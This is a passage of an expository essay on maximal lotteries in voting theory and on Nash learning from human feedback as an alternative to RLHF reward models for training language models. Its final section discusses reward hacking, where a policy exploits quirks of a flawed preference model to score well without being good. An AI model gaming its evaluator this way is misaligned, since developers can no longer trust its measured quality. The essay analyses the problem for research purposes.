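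Brandl and Brandt drop the ordering condition, which they can do because the group chooses among lotteries, where maximal elements exist without it. They assume that each voter's preferences and the group's satisfy continuity, convexity and symmetry, and so can be represented by SSB utilities. They keep independence of irrelevant alternatives, now applied to the lotteries over any subset of the options. Their Pareto condition is slightly stronger than Arrow's. It requires the group to prefer p to q if every voter likes p at least as well as q and at least one strictly prefers p. They replace the ban on dictators with *anonymity*, which requires that the group's preferences not depend on which voter holds which preferences.

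They also need the set of permitted preferences to be rich enough. The set must treat all options alike, allow a voter to be indifferent among all of them, and contain the reverse of every preference in it. For any permitted preference over up to four options, the set must also contain a preference that agrees with it on those options and ranks another option below them all.

By their first theorem, this forces every voter to have pairwise-comparison preferences if there are at least four options. The main reason is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their example, utilities lie between 0 and 1. Voter 1 assigns 1, 0 and 0 to three options, and voter 2 assigns 1/3, 1 and 0. If the group adds up utilities, it prefers the first option to the second by 4/3 to 1. If voter 1's utility for the second option then rises to 1/2, the group switches to the second option, by 3/2 to 4/3, although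 both voters still rank the two options as before. Independence rules this out, because how strongly a voter prefers one option to another shows up only in comparisons that involve a third option, and the group may not use those comparisons to rank the two.

Their second theorem applies when there are at least five options and voters have pairwise-comparison preferences. The only procedures for combining these preferences that satisfy Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives add up the voters' φ with positive weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal. The sum is then the table of majority margins, and its maximal elements are the maximal lotteries.

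The drawback is that the group's preferences can be cyclic, and not only in cases like Condorcet's. Suppose all voters agree on the ranking a, b, c, d. Each of them then has the Steinhaus-Trybula cycle among the lotteries p, q and r from the previous section, and by Pareto so does the group. Unrestricted domain holds only in part, since voters may rank the options however they like, but the ranking then fixes all their preferences over lotteries.

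Arrow's 1963 argument for an ordering also still has some force. If the delegates first choose between A and B and then between the winner and C, they end up with C. If they first choose between B and C and then between the winner and A, they end up with A. They get the mixture only if they consider all the proposals at once, so someone who controls the agenda can still steer the result.

### Merging electorates and copying options

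*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) derives the same rule from conditions that don't refer to preferences over lotteries. In the paper, a voting rule takes the voters' rankings and returns one or more lotteries.

*Population-consistency* requires that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. *Composition-consistency* applies to copies, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. It requires the rule to choose first as if one copy stood for all of them, and then to divide that copy's probability among them as it would if they were the only options.

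Random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, fails the second requirement. Suppose half the voters rank a first, and two thirds of them prefer b′ to b. The other half have the ranking b, b′, a, so two thirds of all voters prefer b to b′. With only b and b′ on the ballot, random dictatorship would give them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so composition-consistency requires 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for b′. But nobody ranks b′ first, so random dictatorship gives it 0 and gives b 1/2.

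No rule that avoids lotteries satisfies both conditions. Among rules that use lotteries and meet some technical requirements, such as continuity, only the maximal lottery rule satisfies both. Brandl and colleagues present this as a way of settling an eighteenth-century dispute between Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Borda's rule gives each option points for its place in each ranking. It is population-consistent but can reject an option that a majority prefers to every other. For example, b beats a by 7 points to 6 when three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, although three of the five voters prefer a to everything else.

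The 2015 proof describes an electorate by fractions, such as five sixths of voters with one ranking and one sixth with another, and so assumes that only shares matter. In June 2026, Brandl and Brandt proved the theorem for electorates with a finite number of voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. They explicitly require that replicating the whole electorate doesn't change the outcome and that adding some single voter can always break a tie. They also weaken the continuity condition and allow irrational probabilities, but still arrive at the same rule.

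The new paper clarifies that the theorem needs an infinite supply of possible options. With any finite supply of four or more, other rules also satisfy all the conditions, although the lotteries they choose are still approximately maximal. The conditions therefore single out maximal lotteries for someone who wants one rule for every conceivable ballot, but not for a town that will only ever have six possible candidates. It is still unknown whether the replication condition is necessary.

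### What voters get

A *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, wins with certainty. Adding copies of an option doesn't change the chances of the others, so a party can't gain by running many near-identical candidates or lose by splitting its vote among them. If every voter prefers one option to another, the less preferred option never wins.

Voters also can't get a worse result by voting, provided they judge lotteries by pairwise comparison. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) gives a short proof. Let p be the maximal lottery when everyone votes and p′ the maximal lottery when some group stays at home. Since p is maximal for the whole electorate, φ(p,p′) ≥ 0 for the electorate's margins. Since p′ is maximal for the remaining voters, φ(p,p′) ≤ 0 for theirs. The group's own φ(p,p′) is the first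 value minus the second, so it can't be negative. By contrast, Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that under every deterministic rule that always elects Condorcet winners, voters can sometimes get a better result by abstaining.

Lying is harder to rule out. Gibbard showed in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only rule that treats voters alike, never picks an option that everyone finds worse than another, and gives nobody a reason to lie, whatever their utilities. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries can't be manipulated when there is a Condorcet winner, but this holds only for voters with pairwise-comparison preferences, not for those who maximize expected utility. Suppose three voters have the rankings b, a, c; a, b, c; and c, a, b, so that a is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter claims to rank them b, c, a, the result is Condorcet's cycle, and each option wins with probability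 one third. By pairwise comparison the first voter gains nothing, since b is as likely as c, but a voter who cares much more about getting b than about avoiding c gains a good deal of expected utility.

Adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to win. If a and b are the only options and two of three voters prefer a, then b has probability 0. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) points out that a third option c can complete a cycle and raise b's probability to 1/3. This is compatible with independence of irrelevant alternatives because that condition applies to the group's preference between a and b, which hasn't changed, and not to their probabilities.

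### Objections to the rule

Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, but argue that chance plays a part only when there is no Condorcet winner (or there is a tie), and that political elections usually have one. In simulations with 15 voters and preferences based on distance, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty. Even without one, the draw is between fewer than four options on average, with up to 30 on the ballot. Ancient Athens chose officials by lot, and lots seem unobjectionable for small, frequent decisions such as where colleagues have lunch.

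This reply is reasonable, but the lottery can still produce a bad outcome. If the delegates had to adopt a single proposal by lot, they would get B with probability 1/6, and 70 of the 100 would then prefer A. If they adopted C without a lottery, at most 55 would prefer any one alternative. People who like lotteries because they give minorities a turn may also find that this rule uses too little chance. If three of five colleagues always prefer the same restaurant, all five eat there every day. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, compares this with giving each of two options a chance proportional to its votes. That avoids a "tyranny of the majority", but with a two-to-one split it satisfies the average voter with probability 5/9, compared with 2/3 under majority rule.

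The rule also ignores how strongly voters feel. Suppose we add an option d to Condorcet's example, and every voter ranks it third of four. The maximal lottery still gives a, b and c a probability of one third each and d a probability of zero. If each voter's utilities are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, from best to worst, the lottery gives each voter an expected utility of about 0.63, while d gives 0.8. All three voters would therefore rather have d for certain.

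Arrow answered that strengths of preference can't be compared between people, so a procedure can't use them meaningfully. His answer doesn't help with d, since each voter prefers d by their own standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen drew the opposite lesson from Arrow's theorem, that rankings provide too little information for good social choices.

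Computer scientists have measured how much a voting rule can lose by using only rankings. Their usual model treats voters and options as points in a space, with voters preferring nearer options. A rule's *distortion* is the worst possible ratio of the total distance it produces to the smallest total available. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), every earlier rule with a distortion below 3 mixes maximal lotteries, or something close to them, with another rule. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) achieves 2.5 by combining maximal lotteries with a rule that also considers which options voters like least. *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (2026) cites a proof that even the worst option a maximal lottery might pick has a distortion of at most 4 + √17, or about 8.1. The loss is therefore limited if strength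 of preference behaves like distance, but without some such assumption, 51 voters who barely care can outvote 49 who care enormously.

A more technical objection is that Brandl and Brandt's theorems exclude most voters who maximize expected utility. If such a voter ranks a above b above c, then φ(a,c) must equal φ(a,b) + φ(b,c). Pairwise comparison scores every strict preference as 1, so this would require 1 = 2. The two kinds of preference coincide only for voters who sort the options into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, and are indifferent within each. For these voters the procedure reduces to approval voting, in which the option acceptable to the most voters wins. For expected-utility voters who make finer distinctions, no anonymous procedure meets the conditions, even if the group's preferences are allowed to be cyclic.

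Brandl and Brandt answer that pairwise-comparison preferences are quite natural, but this does not address voters who do maximize expected utility. The characterization by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig is a better reply, because population-consistency and composition-consistency refer only to rankings and so apply to these voters as well. Maximal lotteries are also efficient for them in a limited sense, since no other lottery is at least as good for all of them, and better for some, under every set of utilities that fits their rankings. Another lottery can still be better for all of them under their actual utilities, as the example with d shows.

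## Training language models on preferences without a reward score

A language model answers a prompt by drawing a response from a probability distribution, so for each prompt it is a lottery over responses. Machine-learning researchers call this lottery a *policy*. Developers who train a policy on human preferences must turn many people's judgments into one lottery, which is the problem maximal lotteries solve for voters. The standard method does this by scoring each response.

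### Reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each response y a single score r(y). The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability that a person prefers y to y′:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a score r(y) and sets the probability that y is preferred to y′ at 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and a lead of about 2.2 gives 0.9. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then train the policy to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under this formula, y wins more than half of its comparisons with y′ only if r(y) > r(y′). A cycle would therefore need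 r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible.

A reward model fitted to cyclic preferences still produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on which pairs people compared. Suppose two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c and two thirds prefer c to a. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers data that include the first two comparisons but not the third. The best fit gives a a reward ln 2 higher than b's, and b a reward ln 2 higher than c's. This implies that 80% of people prefer a to c, when only a third do.

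Comparing all pairs equally often doesn't solve the problem. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted formula reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. Responses with higher scores always have higher average win rates. If every response is equally common, the reward model therefore ranks responses as Borda's rule would and can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

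### The preference game

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, first posted their alternative in December 2023. They train a *preference model*, which takes two responses and gives P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. For two policies π and π′, P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ y′) when y comes from π and y′ from π′. Two players each pick a policy, and each player's payoff is their policy's win rate. Training aims at the policy with the best guaranteed win rate,

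max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

which is an equilibrium of this game. The method is called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF).

Now subtract one half:

φ(π,π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2.

Swapping the policies turns P into 1 − P, so φ changes sign. Because P(π ≻ π′) is an average over independent draws, φ is also linear in each policy. So φ is an SSB utility. The equilibrium is a maximal element, meaning a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

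If the preference model is exact and indifferent people choose at random, the equilibrium is also a maximal lottery. With n people, the majority margin of y over y′ is n(2P − 1), or 2n times φ, and multiplying φ by a positive number doesn't change any preference. Munos and colleagues rely on the same 1928 minimax theorem but cite neither Fishburn nor Kreweras. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states and proves the connection to maximal lotteries. It focuses on the voting rule and cites Fishburn's SSB theory only for the symmetry axiom.

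They also tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which had to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population in which 40% ranked the colours red, green, blue and 60% ranked them blue, red, green. The RLHF policy almost always answered red, the Borda winner, although a majority put blue first. When green was removed from the options, it switched to blue. A policy trained by self-play, a relative of NLHF, answered blue both with and without green. When the population had Condorcet's cycle, the self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy settled on green, although the cycle favours no colour. This confirms the theory when there are only three possible answers and the preferences are read straight from the data, but it doesn't show how well the method works on essays.

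The cycle in this experiment comes from pooling the judges' preferences, since each invented judge had an ordinary ranking. The trained model has learned a lottery that is a reasonable response to their disagreement. This doesn't show whether the model, acting as an agent, would swap red for blue, blue for green and green for red. The money pumps described earlier can exploit an agent that chooses by a cyclic φ, but a policy trained against such a φ need not choose by it.

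### Different answers from the same rewards

RLHF and NLHF can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. Suppose responses a, b, c and d have rewards 30, 20, 10 and 0. These gaps are so large that the better response wins more than 99.99% of comparisons, so people's choices almost exactly match pairwise-comparison preferences. In the lotteries from the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, p always gives c, q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5, and r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

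Policy q has an expected reward of 2/5 × 30 = 12 and p has 10, so a developer maximizing reward would choose q over p. But p beats q whenever q gives d, which is about 60% of the time. As before, q also beats r and r beats p, so the three form a cycle. If only p, q, r and their mixtures were available, NLHF would mix all three, while q and r would tie for the highest expected reward.

If every policy is available, both methods choose a, but they can choose different policies when the options are restricted. Munos and colleagues give an example in which a policy must produce one response exactly twice as often as another, and they point out that a penalty for moving away from the starting model can impose a similar restriction. The difference matters in practice because developers nearly always use such a penalty.

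### Nash-MD and the penalty

The penalty measures how far a policy π is from a reference policy μ, usually the model before preference training. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π,μ), which is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses drawn from π. The payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τKL(π,μ) + τKL(π′,μ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium. To approach it, Munos and colleagues devised an algorithm called Nash-MD, for "mirror descent". Each round has two steps:

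1. Mix the current policy π_t with the reference policy to get an opponent, π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
2. Raise the probability of responses that do well against this opponent: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^μ)).

With step sizes of 2/(τ(t+2)), the policy's divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). This bound applies to the latest policy. Many older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, while the current one may keep circling the equilibrium. Using that average can require storing many versions of a language model, which takes a lot of space. The bound can still shrink slowly. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds if τ is 0.1, and 800,000 if τ is 0.01.

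A weaker penalty is nevertheless desirable if the aim is a maximal lottery. The penalty isn't linear in the policy, so the penalized payoff is no longer an SSB utility, and its equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Suppose a and b are the only responses and 60% of people prefer a. The maximal lottery always gives a. With the penalty, the odds of a against b are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(0.1/τ). If the reference policy gives a 10% of the time and τ is 0.1, the trained policy gives a 23% of the time. If τ is 0.01 instead, it gives a over 99.9% of the time.

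Pásztor and colleagues tried three penalty strengths and got the best results at 0.001. Even a penalty this weak can matter for long texts. A paragraph might have a probability of e^−100 under the reference policy, and a policy that always produced it would incur a penalty of 0.1, which cancels the gain from winning 60% of comparisons instead of 50%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to predict text resembles a random dictatorship in which each person's chance of being picked is proportional to how much they have written. If so, the penalty pulls the result from one voting rule towards another that favours prolific writers.

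### The first experiment

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts. A neural network can't carry out the two steps exactly, so they sampled one response from the current policy and one from an approximate mixture with the reference policy, then used the preference model's verdict to adjust the first. A parameter β set the reference policy's share in the opponent. At β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and at β = 1 it learns only to beat the reference policy. PaLM 2, a Google model of that time, judged the results against an RLHF baseline:

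| β | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response) | 14.8% |

The 59.8% is the best result among a dozen NLHF variants, and the drop to 51.9% at the next setting suggests that some of that result is luck. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the two methods relied on different learned models and nobody tuned them thoroughly. The experiment is better evidence that the method can run on a language model than of how the two methods compare.

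The same results show how maximal lotteries can rank AI models. Marc Lanctot and colleagues explored this application in a 2023 paper on evaluating agents with voting rules. The variant with β = 0.125 beat all 13 other models in the tournament, so the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. Without that variant, β = 0.375 beats all the remaining models, and without either, β = 0.25 does. Three models then form a cycle for fourth place. RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a variant with averaged parameters 51.2% of the time, and that variant beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. The maximal lottery splits fourth place almost evenly among them, which seems right because margins this small could easily be noise.

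### Later algorithms

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that does without the penalty. Each round, the algorithm makes a provisional update from the previous round's feedback, tests the provisional policy, and then makes the real update. After an initial period, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. In simulated games with 10 or 100 responses, the algorithm kept improving after penalized methods had levelled off.

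The proof, however, requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability, which means every response must tie with the equilibrium. This assumption fails if a single gibberish response loses to everything or if there is a Condorcet winner, so the theorem hardly applies to the set of all possible texts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover every preference matrix, and they lacked the computing resources to test the algorithm on a language model.

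Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, train a policy against several opponents at once, which in practice are mostly its own earlier versions. They trained Gemma-2-9B this way and had GPT-5-mini judge the answers. The model scored 52.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 48.0 for the best earlier method they tried, and 57.3 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 56.1. It solved only one of the 30 problems (3.33%) in a mathematics competition where the earlier methods solved none.

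These gains are unlikely to come from handling cycles. The training preferences for this model came from a reward model that gives each response one score, so the responses already had a transitive ranking. Extra players also don't necessarily change the goal. If each player's payoff is their average win rate against the others, as in Wu and colleagues' update rule, and all players end up with the same policy, that policy is again a maximal lottery, ignoring the penalty. In another version, each player has a different reward model, and reaching an equilibrium is not guaranteed.

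Pásztor and colleagues instead let the players move in turn, as in the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of competition. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses a, b, c, 35% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, but the Leader always gives a, because a loses to its best reply by the smallest margin: 60% prefer c to a, whereas 65% prefer a to b and 75% prefer b to c. The Follower then replies with c.

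The Follower is useful when a single user can ask for another try. If the three groups are equally large and the Leader picks at random, a user finds their favourite within two tries 67% of the time and always within three. With independent draws from the maximal lottery, those figures would be 56% and 70%.

In an experiment with a half-billion-parameter model, the Leader tied with Nash-MD, and the Follower beat Nash-MD in 59.4% of comparisons. Part of the Follower's gain comes from extra computation, since its answer takes two generations instead of one. But extra computation doesn't explain all of it, because when the researchers asked the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers, the new answers won only 49.3% of the time. In a larger run with 8 billion parameters, the Follower scored 9.5 points higher than the Leader on AlpacaEval 2 but almost 10 points lower on a test of following explicit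 instructions.

These models are small by 2026 standards, so good results at 9 billion parameters are weak evidence about what NLHF would add to a frontier model. Wu and colleagues name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely deployed systems that were developed using Bradley-Terry pipelines.

### How common are the cycles?

The case for NLHF is strongest if pooled judgments often contain cycles, but few of these experiments measure whether they do. Pásztor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yi Xu and colleagues that found cycles in AI judges' preferences. Pásztor and colleagues' own preference model treats five ratings of each response, such as correctness and verbosity, as five annotators with equal weight. Each annotator has a transitive ranking, so any cycles among responses come from pooling the five. This is a sensible way to represent conflicting standards, but it can't show whether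 an individual human judge has cyclic preferences.

NLHF is also useful when preferences don't form cycles. It chooses Condorcet winners that a reward model may miss, as in the colour experiment, and this requires only that people disagree.

### Random answers

Pásztor and colleagues object that a policy that has to randomize is undesirable where consistency matters. A patient who asks the same medical question twice should presumably not get different recommendations because the judges disagreed. The Leader avoids this by always giving *a*, but 60% of people would prefer *c* to *a*.

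Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the randomness as accurately reflecting disagreement. They concede that a single response will rarely beat all others, so they rely on the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. A maximal lottery picks only from this set. If the set contains twenty good summaries of the French Revolution, it hardly matters which one a reader gets. The same reasoning works poorly for medical advice, where two responses in the set might recommend different treatments.

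### Minority views

Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF reflects the diversity of human preferences better than RLHF. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle among three responses. The NLHF equilibrium gives each response about a third of the probability. When the group sizes change, this equilibrium shifts only slightly, whereas RLHF switches from one response to another.

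Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that with only two responses NLHF, like any maximal lottery, always chooses the one the majority prefers, however small the majority. RLHF does the same, so when opinion is almost evenly split, a tiny shift can make both methods switch completely to the other response. The smooth behaviour in Munos and colleagues' example depends on its preferences being cyclic.

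Kim and colleagues also compared the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against a film chosen at random, RLHF's recommendations won 77.8% of comparisons and NLHF's won 77.1%. But under both methods, at least one film that some people ranked first had no chance of being recommended. Their alternative gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any other response. That rate is an upper limit on the share of people who rank the response first, since those people would choose it in every comparison. Every film's probability was then at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, but the win rate against a random film fell to 59.9%.

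No method can avoid this trade-off. If 51% prefer a to b, choosing the Condorcet winner means always giving a, while any guarantee of proportionality means sometimes giving b. Exact proportionality is also impossible from pairwise comparisons alone. If half of people rank the options a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b, although the share of people who rank a first has dropped from half to zero.

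NLHF is less vulnerable than RLHF to people who misreport their preferences. In the film data, a group that did this could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under NLHF. Kim and colleagues' method reduced the average gain to less than 0.1 points at one of its settings.

### Flawed preference models

An equilibrium protects a policy only against rivals for which the preference model is accurate. Munos and colleagues hope that training on preferences directly will reduce *reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to produce responses that score well without being good. They also argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses the developers sampled, because P(y ≻ y′) is a fact about two responses and the people judging them. This is true with unlimited data covering every pair. But if the data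 contain no comparisons of a with c, the model's estimate for that pair may be wrong, and training will favor responses that the model overrates.

The summarization experiment may show this. The policy trained only to beat the reference policy did so in 94.3% of comparisons according to PaLM 2, the lowest rate of any trained model in the tournament. It may have exploited quirks of its preference model that PaLM 2 didn't share, or it may have stopped learning once it was winning almost every comparison. The penalty partly protects against the first problem, since preference models tend to be most accurate near the responses they were trained on, but it does so by moving the policy away from the maximal lottery.
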